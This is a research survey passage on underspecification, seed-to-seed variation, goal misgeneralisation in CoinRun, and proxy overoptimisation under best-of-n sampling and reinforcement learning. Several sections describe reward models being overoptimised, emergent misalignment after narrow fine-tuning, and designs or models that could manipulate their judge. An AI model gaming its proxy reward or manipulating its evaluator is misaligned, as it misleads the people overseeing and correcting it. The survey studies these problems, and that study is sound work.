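D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its general name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which a shortcut improves accuracy on the training source. For example, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions help a network predict cancer, but the marks won't be there if the network sees the patient before a surgeon does. A structural conflict should give every run the same defect, while underspecification lets the defect vary with the seed.

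They looked for such variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language and hospital records. In one experiment they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the ImageNet photographs. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images, 30 times from a single checkpoint. The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation between runs:

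| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted ones. For every corruption tested, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two contained zero. With 50 and 30 runs these intervals are wide, so modest correlations remain possible. Among the BiT runs, accuracy on ordinary photographs did correlate clearly with accuracy on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Individual answers varied between runs even where average accuracy hardly changed. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers to about half of the ObjectNet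 images, compared with a quarter of the ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

The medical models showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. Across these 100 models, the rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07. The correlation between MNLI accuracy and accuracy on sentences with spelling mistakes, a milder change to the text, was about 0.4. In another 100 models, fine-tuned to score how similar two sentences are, the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women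 in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. This correlation was only weakly related to accuracy on the task, and the accurate models included some with strong gender associations and some without.

### Repeated pretraining of language models

Pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning, so repeated pretraining runs are rare and mostly small. The largest public set is the PolyPythias collection, with ten runs at each of five sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent between runs of the same size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in the training loss. Summary statistics of their weights diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. However, these statistics predicted final performance reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training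 steps.

Individual answers were much less stable than average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between runs it settled at about 0.5. If models spread their answers evenly over four options, κ = 0.5 means two runs choose the same option about 62% of the time. Some of this disagreement must come from questions that such small models can't answer. Measures of gender bias also varied a lot between runs, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable benchmarks rather than to real differences in bias.

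Averages are especially misleading when an ability is either present or absent. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier evidence that, on many tasks, models of the same size either solve the task reliably or fail completely, depending on the seed. Larger models are more likely to succeed. A smooth rise in the average score with size can therefore come from a growing share of successful runs, and an average of 50% may not match any individual model's score. In the paper's own study of ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, these abilities appear abruptly during training, when a model learns a key attention pattern (which earlier words it draws on when processing a given word).

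To get more runs at larger sizes, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used a substitute for full retraining that needs less compute. The experimenters took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training, repeating this 80 times for each mixture of news text and exam questions. Performance on the exam questions fell into clusters. But all the runs started with the same lower layers, so the experiment samples only part of the variation that full retraining would produce.

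*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared three-billion-parameter models trained from three seeds, with and without a preliminary phase of training on artificial data. The effect had the same direction for all three seeds in every category of downstream task. On a grammar benchmark, however, the estimated effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the baseline runs differed from one another by 1.6 points. An experimenter with one run of each kind could have concluded either that the artificial data helped with grammar or that it hurt.

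### An agent trained to reach a coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and lava, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. All 100,000 training levels had the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to get there reliably. When the experimenters moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

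Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent remains capable in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing something other than the training reward. The reward function in CoinRun was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. The proxy is the reward on the training levels, and the goal is the reward on levels where the coin can be anywhere.

Training reward can't distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that just runs right:

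1. In every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end.
2. Both agents can take the same path to it and earn the same reward at the same moment.
3. Any training rule that judges behaviour only by its reward therefore treats them equally, however many levels of this kind it uses.
4. Which agent results depends on what the network and the training algorithm learn more easily.

Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across multiple seeds, but they give no results for individual seeds. By D'Amour and colleagues' reasoning, a defect shared by every run would suggest a structural conflict. CoinRun had no such conflict, since going for the coin would have earned full reward. When two behaviours do equally well in training, different runs may learn different ones, as they did for BERT with swapped subjects, or nearly all runs may learn the same one. Each run took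 about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so a hundred runs would take about 3,000 hours.

When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents missed it much less often at test time, and more randomisation helped further. An agent that always ran right would still get the coin in the other 98% of levels, so it would lose at most 2% of its reward, but even this small penalty changed what training usually produced. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found another way to avoid it. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

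Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze experiment. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around that corner. The agents relied less on location as the region grew, but they still used it until the region was quite large.

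It is hard to say what the CoinRun agents learned. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agents were heading right or heading for the wall. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and each time they went straight through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, so two parts of one network had learned different proxies. The agents also missed the coin slightly less often than they would have if they could not see it. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication that promotes its own training method, likewise found performance 3.63% above expectation. It suggests that the agent may simply have learned to avoid hazards and not get stuck. CoinRun has since become a common example in debates about the goals of AI systems.

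### Accuracy across thousands of models

Proxy scores vary little between training runs that differ only in random seed, but they vary a lot across different models, where they often predict performance elsewhere very well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern vision networks. It compared each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training source (in-distribution) with its accuracy on data from a different source (out-of-distribution).

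They plotted the results on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations of a Gaussian. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The models then lay close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains:

| Training data | Out-of-distribution test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | newly collected images of the same classes | 1,060 | 0.997 |
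| ImageNet | newly collected images of the same classes | 219 | 0.996 |
| satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |

Most models lost accuracy on the new data, so the line wasn't the diagonal, but the loss was predictable from a model's accuracy on the original data. In detailed tests on CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line rather than off it. Even very simple classifiers followed the same line as deep networks.

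Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for training networks to detect tumours and testing them on images from a hospital not included in training. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals had anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on images from the new one. This spread remained after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten runs, so individual seeds weren't the only cause.

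In principle the line can slope downwards. Suppose most pictures of cows in the training set have a green background, while in the new set pictures with a green background usually show a horse. The more a network relies on the background, the better it does on the training set and the worse on the new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such inverse relationships in real data. They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten further seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For almost every network, additional passes slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one.

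The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the models with ten passes. It was most obvious among models trained with an extra term in the loss that forced them to rely on different features. Those models cover a wider range of accuracies, but they aren't draws from ordinary training, so they show that better models for the new hospital exist, but not that SGD often finds them. Without the extra term, the team found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, in four of five further data sets.

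Wrong training labels can also reverse the relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used coloured images of digits in which colour predicted the label better in training than in the new data. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on the new data when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were. The positive relationship returned when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong labels.

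### Why a correlation can disappear among seeds

The results of Miller and colleagues and those of D'Amour and colleagues are compatible. Across a population of models, the covariance between proxy and goal has two parts:

Cov(U, V) = covariance of the recipes' averages + average covariance among seeds of one recipe.

If recipes differ far more than seeds do, the first part dominates. Suppose that recipes' average proxy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that seeds of one recipe have a standard deviation of only 0.1, and that every model's goal score is its proxy score minus 20, plus an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between proxy and goal is then 0.98 across the whole population. Among seeds of a single recipe it is 0.05, and an experimenter would need about 3,000 runs to detect it reliably. The correlation is lower among seeds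 because their proxy scores hardly differ, even though the same rule relates proxy to goal in both cases.

Choosing a recipe with a proxy score 10 points higher raises the expected goal score by 10 points. Choosing the best of 100 seeds by proxy score raises it by 0.25 points, which is small compared with the random variation of 2 points.

In real experiments, even the small differences between seeds may be mostly measurement noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning BERT-base 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points, but the paper estimates that it would be only 0.21 with unlimited test data. On these figures, differences that would persist with unlimited data account for about 7% of the variance in test scores. The top 15% of runs on one held-out set were only 0.09 points better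 than average on another set from the same source. The larger version of BERT was less stable, and some of its runs really were worse than others. Its standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 with unlimited data, so its scores on the two held-out sets were more closely related.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar contrast in their image classifiers. On ordinary photographs, accuracy varied between runs about as much as chance alone would produce. On ObjectNet it varied more than that, so the runs had real differences there that their scores on ordinary photographs could hardly have predicted.

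A correlation across published models therefore supports the prediction that a recipe with better test scores will probably also do better on similar tasks with new data. It is much weaker evidence of how far one run will depart from its recipe's average. It may also differ in sign from the correlation among checkpoints of one run, as the Camelyon17 networks showed. Published models are also a selective sample. Teney and colleagues point out that different architectures often share the same biases, so a collection of many architectures can still leave out whole regions of possible behaviour.

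### Starting from pretrained weights

When developers fine-tune a pretrained network, every run starts from the same pretrained weights, plus random weights for any new layers. Repeating only the fine-tuning therefore shows how models vary given one pretraining run. If that run was unusual, every model built on it can inherit the peculiarity.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well fine-tuned models generalised, across seven seeds with 14 fine-tuning runs each. Those seven seeds ranged from very good to bad, which tends to inflate that share, but it was still 73.6% with 43 randomly chosen seeds and ten fine-tuning runs each. The experimenters also pretrained 100 models, one for each pairing of ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders, and found that good results depended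 on the combination rather than on either alone.

They then held the pretraining loss nearly fixed, much as Garrabrant proposed fixing the score when comparing search methods. For each of 266 seeds, they fine-tuned from a checkpoint whose held-out loss was within 0.005 of 0.960. Although pretraining loss is the usual measure of progress during pretraining, models with practically the same loss generalised very differently after fine-tuning.

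The balance between the two stages isn't always so one-sided. By a similar calculation from the statistics D'Amour and colleagues give for their 100 BERT models, the pretraining seed accounts for only about 16% of the variance on HANS and about 55% on one of the spelling-error tests. These estimates are rough because they are based on five pretraining runs.

In a much larger model, fine-tuning alone can produce wide variation in some behaviours and little or none in others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using a method that adds a small number of trainable weights to the original ones. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or recipe that the experimenters tried. Across three seeds, the model failed to give its result in the requested form in 3% to 41% of answers. But it always reasoned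 in Greek, and the average length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The experimenters estimate that detecting their largest effect on accuracy, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per condition, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

The distribution of trained networks also depends on which random choices the experimenter varies. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests a way to estimate accuracy on new, unlabeled data from how often pairs of models agree. The method works when agreement follows the same line as accuracy. For models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, its average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 15% when the models differed in the random starting weights of their last layer, but 37% when they differed only in data order. With different starting weights,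 agreement followed the same line as accuracy. With different data orders or different subsets of the data, the models agreed with each other on unfamiliar inputs almost as often as on familiar ones.

Pretraining may also determine how a model responds to narrow fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads a model to give harmful or hostile answers to some unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activations on a question before this fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. For one narrow data set, the experimenters also varied the learning schedule to try to reach a different local minimum. They found no strong runs with clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Such solutions may still exist, since the search covered only learning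 schedules for one data set, but the results give no sign that they are easy to reach.

Large pretrained networks make random sampling practical again. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that random changes to a small model's weights almost never make it better at a given task, but a substantial fraction of random changes to a large, well-pretrained model's weights do. A large model can therefore be trained by making many random changes to its weights, keeping the versions that score best on the task, and letting them vote on each answer. This method's results were competitive with those of PPO and GRPO, two standard gradient-based reinforcement learning methods. It resembles guess and check, except that the random draws are concentrated around the pretrained weights instead of around zero. Comparable task scores don't show whether it favours the same functions as gradient-based training.

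## Experiments that optimise a proxy by search and by gradient descent

Garrabrant proposed comparing sampling with local search among candidates that have the same proxy score. Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen wrote code for this comparison at a workshop Garrabrant also attended, and posted the results in answer to his question.

### A small test of Garrabrant's question

Their candidates were lists of ten numbers between 0 and 1. The true utility V and the proxy U were both small neural networks that turn such a list into a score between 0 and 1. The experiment had six steps:

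1. Create V by starting a network with three hidden layers of 10 tanh neurons from random weights and training it for 5,000 steps on 1,023 random data points.
2. Create U by starting a second network of the same shape from new random weights and training it for 1,000 steps to match V at 50 random points.
3. Draw a million candidates uniformly at random.
4. Copy them, and move each copy 50 gradient steps in the direction that improves U.
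5. Sort the originals and the copies into narrow bands of U, and in each band subtract the originals' average V from the copies' average V.
6. Repeat everything ten times and average the results.

At the same proxy score, candidates improved by gradient steps were fairly consistently worse on the true utility than candidates found by sampling, as Garrabrant had feared.

Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen then trained the proxy U to match V's gradient (how steeply V changes in each direction) at the sampled points, instead of V's value. The difference became positive, meaning that gradient steps now gave better candidates than sampling at the same proxy score.

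A plausible reason is that sampling uses only the proxy's values, while gradient steps follow its slopes. A network that matches V at 50 points can still slope the wrong way between them. Developers can rarely use the second method, because someone who can judge a design's quality usually can't say how that quality would change with each of the design's numbers.

As a check, they replaced the gradient steps with a purely random method that drew 100 candidates and kept the one with the highest U. Within each band, this gave the same average V as plain sampling, as expected. They also checked that originals and copies in the same band had similar proxy scores. At the final band width, the average scores differed by at most 0.01, which they judged negligible.

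### Why they trained the true utility first

Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen added the training in step 1 because untrained networks, although already random functions, turned out to be very similar to one another and very smooth, so the proxy learned them easily. Networks trained on random data varied much more.

The inputs probably contributed to this smoothness. All ten numbers are positive, so two random candidates already point in similar directions before the first layer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The smoothness is also an example of the bias towards simple functions that other researchers measured in random networks.

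If V had been an untrained network, 50 examples would have been enough to make U nearly equal to V, and no method of optimising U could have gone far wrong. The experiment would then have suggested that Goodhart's law is a minor problem. The distribution over true utilities therefore determined how hard the proxy problem was before any optimisation began. Training on random data made the problem harder, but we have no reason to think it produces functions that resemble human goals. A wider network or a longer training run would have given a different distribution, and perhaps a different gap between the results of sampling and gradient steps.

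The experiment has other limits. U and V had the same architecture, so the proxy could in principle have represented the goal exactly. The comparison covers only proxy scores that random sampling also reached, although much of the worry about gradient descent concerns scores that sampling would never reach. The experiment searched over inputs to a fixed network, which are like designs an AI system might propose, whereas training searches over the weights.

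### Two kinds of peak

A simple case shows why either random sampling or gradient descent can be safer. Suppose a proxy has two equally high peaks, and the true utility is high at one and low at the other. If half of all starting points lie on the slopes of each peak, gradient steps lead to the bad peak half the time. If the area near the top is also ten times larger at the good peak, only one in eleven high-scoring random draws comes from the bad peak, so sampling is much safer.

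Now suppose that the two peaks have equal areas near the top, but ten times as many starting points lie on the good peak's slopes as on the bad peak's. Gradient steps then end at the bad peak one time in eleven, while half of high-scoring random draws come from it. SGD and the Bayesian posterior can differ for the same reason.

One commenter on Garrabrant's question expected rocket design to resemble the second case. Many designs similar to a working rocket probably almost work too, while a design that spells out a message to its human judge would lose its effect after a few small changes. Local search should then find working rockets more easily than manipulative designs. This is a guess about one problem, but it shows that predicting the outcome requires knowing how well each kind of design tolerates small changes.

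### Best-of-n sampling

The purely random method in the check is called best-of-n sampling. For language models, it means generating n responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Researchers at OpenAI describe it as perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy. They measure the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the distribution of selected responses and the original distribution.

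If no two responses have the same score, this divergence has an exact formula:

1. Rank responses by proxy score, and let u be the share of the original distribution that scores lower than a given response. For an ordinary draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Its density is therefore n·u^(n−1).
3. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over best-of-n draws. The average of log u is −1/n, so the result is

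KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 64, log n is 4.16 and (n − 1)/n is 0.98, so the divergence is 3.17 nats. Dividing by log 2 converts nats to bits, which allows a comparison with Garrabrant's rule that 2^n samples are n bits of optimisation:

| Samples | KL in nats | KL in bits | Bits by Garrabrant's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
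| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.4 | 15.9 |

A filter that kept exactly the top 1/64 of the distribution would have a KL divergence of 6 bits. The KL figure is lower because the best of 64 draws often falls outside the top 1/64.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact for real language models. If a model has only two possible responses, both equally likely, best-of-n can at most make it always give the better one. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when repeated responses are unlikely. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is at most 0.008 nats.

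*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for other divergences. These bounds imply that χ² is at most n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or about 31 for n = 64. With Gaussian proxy scores, the sharper version of Laidlaw and colleagues' bound then rules out a loss on the goal only if the correlation between proxy and goal is above about 0.91.

Best-of-n also satisfies the doubtful premise of the correlation argument, that a selected model does as well on the goal as an ordinary draw with the same proxy score. The draws are independent, so once we know the winner's proxy score, we learn nothing more about its goal value V from the others' lower scores.

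An idealised form of reinforcement learning has the same property. Developers often maximise the proxy score U minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. As Beirami and colleagues note, the optimal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(U/β), up to a constant. Two responses to the same prompt with the same proxy score get the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities don't change. Actual reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights by gradient steps and isn't guaranteed to reach this solution.

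### Overoptimising a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

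For both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that these curves fit the gain in gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they erode. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

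Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. For best-of-n, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger, so larger reward models could withstand more optimisation.

Best-of-n leaves the relation between proxy and goal unchanged at each proxy score, so the decline means that the responses with the highest proxy scores must already have been worse, on average, than those with somewhat lower scores. This could not have happened if proxy and gold score had been jointly Gaussian with a positive correlation. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after it stops helping.

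Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in gold score, partly because a network can change in ways that add to the divergence but affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise. The number of bits of optimisation is therefore not enough to predict how well a gradient method will do on the goal.

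The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning initially had a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but its gold score later peaked higher. This comes close to Garrabrant's comparison, but the plot shows averages. Two methods with the same average proxy score can have different spreads around it, and that alone can produce different average gold scores.

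### Later work on reward models

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model in which each possible response has an independent Gaussian gold score with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain in gold score is at most

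σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons can only give information about the responses that appear in them, of which there are at most 2M. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this ceiling. More data raises it very slowly, since squaring the number of comparisons increases the ceiling by only about 40%.

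Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, one based on log M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. The first two fit almost equally well, so the data for that proxy don't determine the exact form. Results were similar with best-of-n and with the idealised solution for reinforcement learning, which they approximated by reweighting sampled responses. They didn't train a policy by gradient descent, so these results can't show how such training differs from sampling.

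In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies by fine-tuning language models to write short stories that a proxy preferred. The proxies were other language models, which judged stories by comparing two at a time. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, writers trained with verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge.

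When the judges and writers had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained with the verdict-only judge reached a peak rating of 961. The writer trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. A proxy's accuracy on a fixed set of examples therefore did not predict how well it would work once training changed the stories it judged. But the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge is also only a model, which matched human readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

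### Random environments and random rewards

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how often the true reward falls as a proxy is optimised harder. They used a range of small environments, including grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and environments with random transitions. In each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the other. They then computed policies for each proxy at a series of optimisation pressures, from nearly random behaviour to nearly optimal.

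The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure includes drops of any size, and many were small. In follow-up runs on random environments, the fitted average drop was roughly 1% to 3% of the gap between the worst and best policies. Drops were larger for proxies further from the true reward, and smaller for agents that gave little weight to future reward. The 19.3% depends on how the experimenters drew environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice.

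Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops with the geometry that Skalse and colleagues used, in which a policy is a point given by its visit counts and a reward is a direction. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat walls. Far from the walls, an optimiser can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. An optimiser that reaches a wall has to move along it, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

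Take a two-dimensional case with an angle of 40° between proxy and true reward. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction pointing straight out through the wall, with the true reward on the same side of the proxy as that outward direction. For rewards of length 1, each unit of movement along the wall then changes the proxy by sin φ and the true reward by sin(φ − 40°):

| Position | Change in proxy | Change in true reward |
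|---|---|---|
| away from any wall | +1.00 | +0.77 |
| wall with φ = 60° | +0.87 | +0.34 |
| wall with φ = 40° | +0.64 | 0 |
| wall with φ = 20° | +0.34 | −0.34 |

Each time the optimiser reaches another wall, the proxy rises more slowly, which corresponds to a smaller φ. The risk to the true reward therefore grows with optimisation.

This leads to a rule for stopping early. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, the optimiser should stop once the proxy rises by less than sin θ per unit of movement (for a proxy of length 1). In the table, the true reward stops rising when this rate falls to 0.64, which is sin 40°. The rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but it often stopped the optimiser too soon, losing between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. It also needs a reliable upper limit on θ.

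The explanation assumes that the optimiser takes the steepest path through the space of visit counts. Karwowski and colleagues expect most methods to roughly follow such a path, but they computed their policies directly, without neural networks. Gradient descent on a network takes the steepest path through the space of weights, which may not be the steepest path through the space of visit counts.

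### When gradient descent resembles sampling

Treating optimisation as sampling gives the right relation between proxy and goal for best-of-n and for idealised reinforcement learning, because both change probabilities only according to the proxy score. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to match sampling in this way. Gradient steps did worse than sampling in Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's first test and better in their second. SGD also did better than sampling in Peleg and Hein's experiment, where the candidates were network weights. So we can't predict from the sampling picture alone whether a trained network will do better or worse on the goal than a random draw with the same proxy score.

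Another commenter on Garrabrant's question raised a further problem with toy utilities. If a system starts in a random state, changes that improve the proxy don't systematically harm anything else that matters. Real systems have usually been optimised to some extent already, so improving one measure often makes something else worse. The commenter's example was the story of Soviet factories that had targets for the number of nails and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The walls in Karwowski and colleagues' explanation have a similar effect, because the true reward can keep rising with the proxy until the optimiser reaches a wall. A random network used as a true utility may not contain any such trade-off.

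A commenter who had run similar simulations said that people usually choose a proxy because of a mistaken belief about what causes what, and that random proxies don't reproduce those mistakes. A toy utility also can't reproduce manipulation, because a list of ten numbers can't contain an argument that misleads a judge. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their language models to be capable of manipulating the proxy, and they warned that their fitted curves might fail for models that are.

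## Estimating the distribution for large networks

To predict what training will produce, we need probabilities for particular outcomes under P_SGD. We could estimate them directly by training many networks and counting how often each outcome occurs, but this becomes impractical long before networks reach the sizes people argue about.

### The cost of counting

Suppose a fraction p of training runs produce some behaviour. Over n independent runs, the observed fraction has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To make that error a tenth of p itself, an experimenter needs

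n = 100 · (1 − p)/p

runs. This is 100 runs for a behaviour that occurs half the time, 9,900 for one that occurs 1% of the time, and about 100 million for one that occurs once in a million runs.

A set of runs that never show the behaviour is also weak evidence. If the behaviour has probability p, all n runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The runs exclude a value of p at 95% confidence if this number is below 5%, so for large n the highest value they leave open is about 3/n:

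| Runs, none with the behaviour | Highest probability left open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The PolyPythias collection has ten runs at each size, and McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, but a developer usually trains its largest model only once. If each run took three months and cost $100 million, 9,900 runs in succession would take about 2,500 years and cost nearly a trillion dollars.

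Using smaller models makes it practical to count outcomes over many training runs. The computation in a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so one large run takes about as much computation as 10,000 runs of a model with a hundredth of the parameters and a hundredth of the data. Those 10,000 runs are enough to estimate the probability of an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs, but only for the small model. Probabilities can change with model size, as they did for the language abilities that a larger share of seeds acquired in larger models.

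### The volume around one trained network

Another approach is to extract a probability from a single finished network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how likely random initialisation would be to hit a network that behaves almost exactly like a given trained one. Their method works like this:

1. Take a trained network, which they call the anchor, and a set of inputs. For any other setting of the weights, measure the difference in behaviour by the average KL divergence between the two networks' outputs.
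2. Set a limit on the divergence, usually 0.01 nats. The anchor's neighbourhood contains every point that one can reach from the anchor in a straight line without exceeding the limit.
3. Pick a random direction and search along it for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit.
4. Repeat for many directions. With d parameters, the volume of the neighbourhood is proportional to the average of r^d.
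5. To turn the volume into a probability, weight the points along each direction by the density of the initialisation distribution.

Step 5 also keeps the answer finite. Some weights have no effect on behaviour, such as those attached to pixels that are blank in every image, so the neighbourhood extends infinitely in those directions.

The average in step 4 is the hard part. In a network with 31 million parameters, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to it. The average therefore depends on extremely rare directions that a sample will almost certainly miss.

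An ellipsoid with 1,000 dimensions already shows the problem. Suppose half of its semi-axes have length 1 and half have length 10. In nearly every random direction, the surface is about 1.4 from the center, because the short axes mostly determine the distance. A sphere with the same volume would have a radius of about 3.2, so a volume estimate based on typical directions is too small by a factor of about 10^350.

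Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with importance sampling. They oversample directions that are likely to be long, then divide each contribution by a factor that corrects for the oversampling. To guess which directions are long, they use the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps for each weight. A small average suggests that the weight can change a lot without affecting behaviour. In a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, this method gave much larger volume estimates than uniform sampling. Using the full matrix of second derivatives hardly helped, which surprised them.

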